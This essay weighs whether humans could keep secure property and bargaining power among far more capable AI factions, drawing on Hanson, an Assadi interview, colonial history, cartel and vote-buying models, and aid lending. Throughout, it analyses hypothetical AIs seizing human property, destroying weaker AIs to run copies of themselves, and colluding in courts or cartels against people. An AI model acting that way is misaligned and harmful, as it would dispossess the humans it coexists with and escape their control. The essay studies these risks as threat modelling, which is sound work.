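In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares people in a world of vastly more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire in. The retiree has few skills to sell, so he looks for low prices and protection from thieves, and hardly cares how the locals answer surveys about their values. Hanson argues that people should likewise care less about what robots want than about whether robots obey a law that protects property. He thinks people could prosper for a long time on their "retirement income", even if no faction takes their side, provided robots use the same law with people as among themselves.

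Assadi offers a reason to expect this condition to hold:

- AIs with different goals need secure property in order to trade and invest with one another.
- If they seized what humans own, each of them would wonder whether it might be next.
- That doubt would cost them more than the seizure brought in.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't do this partly out of affection for Alaskans, but more because nobody in the country would feel their property was safe afterward.

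Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have property, but in their game the AIs stay peaceful because they gain from trading with people. Assadi assumes no such gain, and in his version people may do no work and live on rents and dividends. If he is right, Mohseni's objection that AIs will stop needing people is much weaker, because the law would protect even people whose work is worthless to the AIs.

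Assadi's main evidence that insecure property is ruinous comes from Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories. In Filan's interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent, and urban wages by about two thirds. But Russia was also fighting a civil war after a world war, and the Bolsheviks took property from nearly everyone who had any. The case shows that an economy can collapse when nobody's property is safe, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a group seizes property only from outsiders.

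Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objects that property rights are useful because they encourage people to work and invest, so if humans produce nothing, AIs could exclude them and keep the rules for those who do produce. Assadi replies by imagining three kinds of AI, A, B and C, from weakest to strongest. When B and C consider robbing humans, the A systems still do useful work, but they expect newer models to make them obsolete eventually. They would then own things and produce nothing, like the humans, so they have reason to oppose a rule that only the useful may own property.

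The reply depends on AI continuing to improve, because otherwise the A systems would have nothing to fear. Assadi considers whether upgrades could always keep those systems useful, and asks why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thinks upgrading people would be harder because nobody designed their brains for it.

Assadi adds that even an AI that could never become obsolete might hesitate to rob humans. If such AIs did 60 percent of the world's work and robbed humans, the weaker AIs doing the other 40 percent might refuse to work for the same pay. Filan points out that the strong AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on their computers, a temptation that human conquerors never had. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap models may always be the best choice for simple jobs, so the strong AIs would soon have to build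 more of them.

Assadi admits that his argument fails if one AI becomes able to do everything alone. He guesses that the chance of a sudden runaway improvement in AI software is 5 to 10 percent. He also guesses that the risk of a disaster such as human extinction would be about 5 to 10 percent if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't. He works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers.

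### Rules that stopped at a border

The most damaging reply to Hanson comes from colonial history. European powers fought one another constantly but still divided much of the world between them. In one version of the reply, a prophet in a Native American nation gives his people disastrously wrong advice. He tells them that they will benefit from whatever laws keep the peace among the Europeans, and that they need only register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power.

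In 1884 and 1885, representatives of fourteen governments met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory. A state that took a new stretch of coast had to notify the others so that they could object. No African government took part. The rules worked well enough among the signatories, and taking African land did not make Belgians' property at home less secure.

Assadi thinks people exaggerate how much conquerors took. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the princes of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only to independent India in 1948. When the Mongols conquered northern China, some planned to kill the inhabitants and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead. These cases support his argument less than they seem to, because the survivors were suppliers in the terms of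 the walk-away test. The Mongols spared people who could pay taxes, and the Spanish found local kings useful for running the country.

The removal of the Cherokee is a closer test, because they had adopted American-style farming and government and held treaties with the United States. Thomas Jefferson had pushed Native nations to exchange most of their land for plows and training, with their borders recognized around the rest. Andrew Jackson's government broke the treaties and sent the Cherokee west. Assadi argues that this was irrational even by selfish standards, because it gave other nations good reason to distrust American offers and fight, which made later wars more costly. That may be true, but those wars were with other outsiders, and the Georgia settlers who took over the Cherokees' farms still trusted their own property deeds.

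Societies have also excluded people who lived among them. Under English common law, a husband gained control of most of his wife's property when they married. This rule lasted for centuries alongside a flourishing market in land. It did not make husbands fear for their own property, because they did not expect to become wives.

Assadi attributes the worst colonial cases to the two sides never having shared a legal system. He thinks British settlers in Tasmania, who faced people with no government to negotiate with, came closest to taking everything. AIs, by contrast, would develop under human law. As an example of parties with very different abilities coexisting under one law, he notes that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach. But the ice cream seller is safe because Amazon can't overrule the police.

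AIs with their own courts could also use them against people. The economist Tyler Cowen saw this problem in 1992 in proposals to replace the state with private protection agencies. When their customers quarrel, these agencies need a way to settle disputes without fighting. Cowen argued that a network of agencies able to make its members accept its rulings could also punish a member for cutting prices, or shut out a newcomer. David Friedman, who favors such agencies, replied that they would arrange arbitration in pairs, so there would be no central body to punish anyone. If AI factions did build a central court, it could protect people, as Hanson hopes, but it could equally well organize the coalition that Yudkowsky fears.

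### What would make excluding humans costly

Assadi's argument depends on how much an AI's own property would lose value after a seizure. Suppose an AI discounts future income at 5 percent a year, so that property bringing in 1 a year is worth 1 / 0.05 = 20 to it. If the seizure led it to expect an extra 1 percent chance each year of losing that property, the value would fall to about 1 / 0.06 = 16.7. To come out ahead, the AI would have to increase its property by more than a fifth through the seizure, which the AIs as a group can do only if people own more than a sixth of all property.

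| Added yearly risk an AI sees to its own property | A seizure pays if people own more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 5% | 50% |

The table assumes that seizing property takes no resources and destroys nothing, so it is pessimistic about people's prospects. It also shows how being poor might help them. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, and the less people own, the less fear of being the next target it takes to deter AIs from seizing it. But if no AI thinks it could be next, as no husband did, AIs gain by taking from people however little they have.

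That fear would be stronger if human and AI property rights were hard to tell apart. If people and AIs held land and shares through the same kinds of companies and accounts, a faction that wanted to cancel only the human claims would have to sort them, and AIs might worry that their own claims would be cancelled by mistake. A ledger such as bitcoin's, which records keys and not owners, makes sorting harder still. A separate property code for AIs would do the sorting in advance. Similarly, Assadi argues that denying AIs any rights would make "AIs against humans" the obvious way to form sides, and he notes that slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people.

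Owning property jointly with an AI faction protects people less dependably than the faction having a claim on them, such as a loan. If faction A has lent a farmer 60 against her farm, A loses its security when faction B takes the land, so A has a reason to defend her. If A and the farmer own the farm jointly, A gains when someone cancels her half.

Reputation protects people only when the observers think they could be treated the same way. A faction of AIs that broke its word to people might lose the trust of older, weaker AIs but keep that of its equals, much as the United States lost the trust of Native nations farther west but kept that of its own citizens. Assadi guesses that AIs are most likely to rob people if a sharply separate and very powerful society of AIs suddenly meets human society. He is more hopeful if many kinds of AI join organizations of people and machines over a long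 period.

With more AIs, there is also a greater chance that one will break a shared rule. Filan supposes that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing something from people, and that once one has done it, the others have less reason to hold back. If the AIs act independently, the chance that at least one starts is about 39 percent with 100 AIs and about 92 percent with 500. Assadi finds this concerning but thinks that AIs might police one another to save the system, as the United States should have policed the settlers who entered Cherokee land. In that case, having more factions could also give people more defenders.

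Even a law that included people might not give them much. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a later essay on Hanson's blog, argues that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many of a person's descendants alive among much richer neighbors. It concedes that those neighbors might outbid them for scarce things such as seaside houses, in which case people would be better off among neighbors who prefer mountains. Farmland is scarce too, so richer neighbors might also outbid people for the land they need to grow food.

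Factions could also take things from people lawfully. In eighteenth-century England, Parliament passed thousands of acts that turned common land into private farms. Property became more secure and harvests probably grew. Many villagers who had grazed a cow or gathered firewood there by custom had no legal title, and they received nothing.

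## Organized human groups as bargainers

If AI factions form a cartel, people who bargain as a group might still get the terms that competing factions would have offered them anyway. This depends on what the group can withhold and whether its members stay united when a faction approaches them one by one.

### A union against a buyer cartel

*Countervailing power* is the bargaining strength that one side of a market builds by organizing against a strong other side. In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it the best answer to economic power. His examples include trade unions, which bargain with large employers, and chain stores, which buy from large food companies. According to *Galbraith and Economic Power* (2024), most economists avoid the subject of power by assuming an economy of many small and medium-sized firms.

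In the earlier wage example, attracting L workers took a wage of 10 + L, each worker's output was worth 70, and a buyer cartel hired 30 people at 40. Suppose the workers form a union and refuse to work for less than 55. The cartel then hires 45 people at 55, so pay and employment both rise.

The cartel hired few workers because each extra one meant a raise for all the others. The union's wage floor of 55 removes that reason, so employment rises. Everyone already earns 55, so each additional worker, up to the forty-fifth, costs the cartel 55 and produces 70. The forty-fifth is the last who will work for 55. A forty-sixth would cost 101, because the cartel would have to raise everyone's pay to attract them.

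| | No union | Floor of 55 | Floor of 70 | Floor of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 30 | 45 | 60 | 0 |
| Workers' surplus | 450 | 1,012.5 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Buyers' profit | 900 | 675 | 0 | 0 |
| Total gain | 1,350 | 1,687.5 | 1,800 | 0 |

A floor of 70 gets the union's members everything that competing buyers would have paid, but at 71 each worker costs more than they produce, and the cartel hires nobody. The floor has to stay at or below what the work is worth to the buyer, and the union may not know what that is. If a worker's output were equally likely to be worth 50 or 70, a floor of 50 would guarantee a surplus of 800. A floor of 70 would bring 1,800 half the time and nothing the other half, which is better on average, at 900, but leaves everyone idle half the time. The factions also have a reason to claim that the output is worth 50 when it is worth 70.

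Machines lower the highest useful floor. If a machine does the same work for 40, that floor is 40, and the cartel hires nobody at a floor of 55. Organizing can make up for a lack of rivalry among buyers but not for a lack of demand, so a union can add at most what competition between factions would have added to its members' surplus. That maximum falls from 1,350 to 1.5 once a machine can do the work for 12.

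### When two strong sides share the gains

According to Econlib, Galbraith argued that large unions offset the power of large firms, and that these competing centers of power protected consumers. George Stigler objected in 1954 that two strong sides might share the gains at outsiders' expense.

The medical-advice cartel shows how this could happen. It sells 40 hours at 60 and earns 1,600. Suppose the technicians who maintain its machines form a union that it can't do without. If the union demands half the profit as a lump sum, patients still pay 60 and gain nothing. If it instead charges a fee per hour sold, it earns the most with a fee of 40. The cartel passes on part of the fee by raising its price to 80, and it sells only 20 hours. The union earns 800 and the cartel 400, while the patients' surplus falls from 800 to 200 because the union and the cartel each add a markup.

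In the wage example, by contrast, the factions' customers should gain, because 45 workers produce 50% more than 30. A union helps outsiders when the employer was keeping wages down by hiring too few people, but hurts them when it adds its own markup to that of a seller already charging too much.

### What people could withhold

A *bloc* here means any group that can get its members to withhold something together, such as a state, a union or an alliance of states. Its threat is credible if the bloc would carry it out once the faction refused to give in.

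If the 30 workers strike for a year, the cartel loses 900 in profit and the workers lose 450 in surplus. But the workers also go without 1,200 in wages, which they need to buy food. A faction that needs no food may be able to wait longer, even if it loses more. Once a machine can do a worker's job for 40 a year, a year's strike costs the cartel only 225. If the machine costs 12, the strike costs the cartel 1.

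| What the bloc withholds | When the threat is credible |
|---|---|
| Labor | The members can live without wages for longer than the faction can do without their work |
| Land | The land earns nearly as much in another use, and the faction has not yet built on it |
| Electricity | Operators can cut off the faction without cutting off hospitals and homes, and it has no power plants of its own |
| Chips | Nearly all the producers of advanced chips join in and can afford the lost sales |
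| Legal recognition | Courts still bind the faction's rivals, and the state can manage without the faction's taxes |
| Help to a rival | Some rival wants the help, and the bloc would be no worse off if that rival won |

These threats also differ in how quickly they take effect. A faction that loses electricity stops at once, but one that can't buy chips still has its existing ones. A chip embargo therefore threatens a faction's growth more than its survival. It would matter most to a faction afraid of falling behind a rival and might matter little to one that already dominated.

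Human groups lose less by withholding legal recognition than by withholding anything else on the list. Strikers lose their wages, whereas a court that refuses to hear a faction's lawsuits loses almost nothing, so a faction should find the threat easy to believe. Some people would still be hurt, such as a builder whose contract with the faction became worthless, and they would have reason to lobby the state to back down.

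Threatening to help faction B gives a bloc leverage over faction A only if A thinks B would accept the help and treat the bloc tolerably afterward. The bloc also loses that leverage once it has handed B its best technology, because A then gains nothing by making concessions. A bloc that gives its help gradually therefore keeps more bargaining power than one that gives it all at the start.

Blocs that bargain separately can leave each other worse off. Two towns that would otherwise undercut each other get a higher price by bargaining together. If one alliance controls chips, another controls electricity, and the faction needs both, the alliances gain by agreeing on a lower combined price than they would charge separately, like two toll-takers on one road.

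### Buying a majority for almost nothing

A faction would rather divide a bloc than pay it. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that a group that decides by vote can be much cheaper to bribe than one person, even though there are more people to pay. The paper's example is a property developer and three neighbors who own a green space together.

Suppose instead that three towns own a dam, and a majority can vote to hand it over to a faction. Losing the dam would cost each town 50, and the faction would gain 60. The faction promises each town 1 for voting yes, plus another 50 if that town's vote is decisive. The table shows what one town ends up with, depending on how the other two vote.

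| The other two towns | It votes no | It votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote no | 0 | 1 |
| One votes yes, one votes no | 0 | 1 |
| Both vote yes | −50 | −49 |

Each town is better off by 1 if it votes yes, whatever the others do, so all three vote yes. No single vote is decisive, because the result would be the same if any one town switched, and the faction pays 3 for a dam whose loss costs the towns 150. A single town that owned the dam would have demanded at least 50.

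The trick works on a group of any size under any majority rule short of unanimity. Talking beforehand doesn't protect the towns, because each still does better by voting yes, whatever it has promised. According to the abstract of Dal Bó's 2007 version, the key condition is that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from others.

Dal Bó thinks the result may help explain why some interest groups seem to get far more from politicians than they spend on influencing them. He cites American data in which the benefits were around 10,000 times what the groups spent. That figure could have other explanations. For example, the politicians might have granted the favors anyway.

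The towns also have to believe that the faction would pay the 50 if it came due. A corporation that lobbies one legislature after another has a reputation to protect, and a long-lived faction might too. Dal Bó reports that an outsider can no longer get the vote for free when a second outsider also makes offers, though it still can if entering the contest costs even a little. A rival faction that expected an expensive bidding war might stay out, leaving the towns no better off.

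### Protecting the vote

If the towns vote by secret ballot, the faction can't tell whose vote was decisive. It can pay only for the result, and to be sure of winning it has to offer two of the towns 50 each. A faction that would gain 60 from the dam gives up, but one that would gain 120 still buys the result for about 100, although the three towns together lose 150.

Requiring unanimity raises the price to 150, since every vote is then decisive. But it also lets any one town block a sale that would benefit them all. Dal Bó considers a compromise, in which the group votes by majority but can switch to unanimity when it feels under pressure. How well this works depends on how many votes the switch takes:

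- If all three towns have to agree to switch, the faction needs to compensate only one of them for blocking it, so the dam costs about 50.
- If two votes are enough, the dam costs about 100.
- If any one town can demand the switch, it costs 150, but each town then has a veto over everything.

The towns could also sign a binding contract under which any town that votes yes pays a large fine to the others. Dal Bó suggests that political parties do something similar for legislators by enforcing deals among them. Fines work only if members can afford them and somebody can collect them. Voting must also be open, so a group generally has to choose between fines and a secret ballot.

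Secrecy is less useful when the voters are delegates who answer to others. Suppose a delegate who helps give away the dam loses 50 from the loss of the dam and a further amount from angering the people at home. If that further loss is only 10, open voting is dangerous, because the faction can win all three votes for about 30. Under a secret ballot, people at home couldn't tell who was responsible and would replace all three delegates, so the faction would have to pay two of them 60 each, or 120 in total. Once the loss from anger exceeds 100, open voting is no cheaper for the faction than a secret ballot, and it lets people see which delegates to replace. Dal Bó therefore prefers secrecy for general elections but sees a case for open votes in legislatures, provided that citizens can judge what their representatives are doing.

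Simpler bribes can be cheap too. In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, the members of a committee coordinate on whichever response to the bribes suits them best. The buyer still gains by bribing more members than it needs, because each vote is then less likely to be decisive and members will sell their votes for less. The paper uses this result to explain how the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa went about bribing a jury.

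Dal Bó also considers bribes that depend on the share of votes cast for each side, which a buyer can see even when ballots are secret. They work only if voters know what others have been offered, so he thinks that rigging a general election this way would probably require advertising in the mass media, which would make the bribery hard to hide. A faction that already talked to most voters every day might have less need to advertise, though each voter would still have to believe that the others had heard the same offer.

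### Signing people up one at a time

A faction can also divide people who never vote on anything together. In *naked exclusion*, a seller gets customers to promise not to deal with its rivals, solely to keep those rivals out. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) gives the example of a market with 100 customers in which a new seller needs at least 15 to cover its costs. The existing seller only has to sign up 86, which leaves 14 for the new seller. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects the new seller to stay away, and so loses nothing by signing.

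Suppose ten towns buy electricity from faction A, and faction B will build a power station if at least three towns are free to buy from it. If B stays out, A earns an extra 10 from each town and each town loses 13, because a monopoly price costs buyers more than it earns the seller, as with the medical-advice cartel. To keep B out, A needs eight towns to sign contracts not to buy from B. Fully compensating those eight towns would cost 104, but A would gain only 100.

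A can still get the signatures for a token sum if it asks the towns one after another, with each knowing how the earlier ones answered:

1. Suppose the first town refuses. A pays the second and third towns 13 each to sign, and now needs six of the remaining seven.
2. If the fourth town refuses, A needs all six that are left. They would cost it 78, but keeping B out would earn it 80 from the eight towns that haven't signed. A would therefore pay.
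3. The fourth town can see that refusing won't bring B in, so it signs for almost nothing. The towns after it do the same.
4. The first town's refusal would therefore cost A only 26 and wouldn't bring B in either. Knowing this, the first town signs for almost nothing, and by the same reasoning so do the others.

Together the towns lose 130, even though each made the best choice available to it. If B needed only one customer, A's plan would fail, because any town could bring B in by itself and would demand 13. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected parts of the original analysis in 2000. Rasmusen and colleagues replied that such contracts are normally too expensive to be worthwhile and are profitable only under limited conditions.

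Judges have seen some contracts as exclusionary, though skeptics have argued that firms would not find such contracts profitable unless they were efficient. In one case from the 1991 paper, the aluminum producer Alcoa got electricity companies to promise not to supply its rivals. The case is close to the AI setting because AI, like aluminum smelting, takes a great deal of electricity.

The model assumes that B appears only after the towns have decided. A real rival could approach the towns first and sign up three of them. They should be easy to persuade, since each would gain 13 from its arrival. A human bloc that wanted to keep two factions in business might likewise commit some of its members to the weaker one early.

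An *equal-treatment clause*, which requires the seller to offer every customer the same terms, stops A from paying only the towns it needs. Fully compensating all ten towns would cost 130, more than A can gain. The clause can still fail, because towns that expect one another to sign will sign without compensation. The working-paper version of an experiment on exclusion compares their position to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but nobody wants to be the only one who does.

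In that experiment, reported in *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009), people played the seller and the buyers. When the seller had to make equal offers, letting the buyers talk to each other reduced exclusion and led the seller to offer more. When the seller could make different offers, it responded to the buyers' communication by favoring some over others, and exclusion became more likely. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) found that sellers who approached buyers one after another excluded the rival significantly more often than sellers who approached them all at once.

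An equal-treatment clause would not have helped the three towns with the dam, because the faction made them all the same offer. A secret ballot would not help the ten towns, because A has to know who has signed its contract. A binding joint offer works in both cases. If the ten towns agreed to sign together or not at all, A would have to pay 130 and would give up. But the agreement needs an enforcer, such as a court or a trusted party that holds a deposit from each town. B might volunteer to enforce it, since B gains if the towns keep to the agreement.

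### Poor countries between rival lenders

Governments of poor countries have long bargained with much stronger parties that compete for their favor. In a 2016 article on competition and collaboration among donors, the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith treat aid as part of a deal in which the donor gets a policy it wants. The menu-auction formula used to price the grid connection implies that such a government should do well when donors want opposite policies, and should get no more than its own costs when they want the same one.

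World Bank loans give some evidence on this. The Bank attaches conditions to its loans, such as cutting a budget deficit or selling state companies, and borrowers usually want fewer of them. China attaches few or no policy conditions, and more often asks for contracts for Chinese companies or for natural resources as security. *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez, 2015) uses data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 to test whether the Bank asks less of countries that can also borrow from China.

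When Chinese aid to a country grew to about 2.7 times its previous level (one unit on a logarithmic scale), the Bank attached 16 percent fewer conditions the following year. A loan that would have carried 20 conditions carried about 17. The abstract of the version published in 2017 reports 15 percent fewer conditions for every "percentage-point increase" in Chinese aid, which makes the effect sound far stronger than the working paper's measure implies.

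The effect is also somewhat fragile. It disappeared when the analysis kept only the statistically significant control variables, though it came back when Hernandez included aid from the other new donors. The figures for Chinese aid come from media reports, and Hernandez counts conditions but could not measure how demanding each one is. Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan later found that Chinese aid did not affect how strict the Bank's conditions were.

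The simple averages suggest that bargaining strength matters. Among middle-income countries, those that received more than the average amount from China, India and three Arab donors averaged 14.6 conditions per World Bank project, compared with 24.1 for the others. Among low-income countries, the difference was less than one condition. These averages don't account for other differences between the countries.

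Aid from the rich Western countries and Japan had no such effect. Countries that received more of it had more World Bank conditions, 17 on average compared with 11.8. Hernandez argues that these donors are unlikely to undercut the Bank because they are among its most influential members. A second lender was therefore useful to a poor country only if it was a real rival of the first. Similarly, a second AI faction would probably not help human groups bargain if it had an understanding with the first.

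Lenders have trouble keeping to such an understanding. *A Strategic Political Economy of Aid* models donors who react to one another's decisions, partly to explain why attempts to get them to collaborate keep producing disappointing results.

Some governments visibly chose between offers. After Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund planned to lend for reconstruction if the government opened its markets, became more transparent and stopped using oil as security for short-term loans. China offered $2 billion secured on oil, with 17 years to repay, and Angola took it. In 2011, after the fall of President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt dropped a $3 billion loan it had already agreed with the two institutions and accepted $1 billion from Qatar and Saudi Arabia with no conditions.

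The Democratic Republic of the Congo had less room to bargain. In 2008 it negotiated a deal with Chinese companies worth $9.2 billion, at least 90 percent of the country's yearly output. The older lenders could refuse it debt relief if it went ahead, so the government reduced the deal to $3 billion and stopped offering its mines as security.

Rivalry among lenders benefited the governments that did the bargaining, but their citizens may have gained less. The conditions that Angola and Egypt escaped included greater transparency in public finances and, in Egypt's case, subsidies better targeted at those who needed them. Hernandez remarks that the Arab offer was more attractive to an Egyptian government that wanted to stay in power. The leaders of a human bloc might also accept a faction's offer that suited them better than it suited their members.

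None of these lenders could seize what a borrower refused to sell, but rival patrons have sometimes gone further than lending. During Angola's civil war, Cuba sent troops to fight for the side armed by the Soviet Union, and South Africa sent troops to fight for the side armed by the United States.
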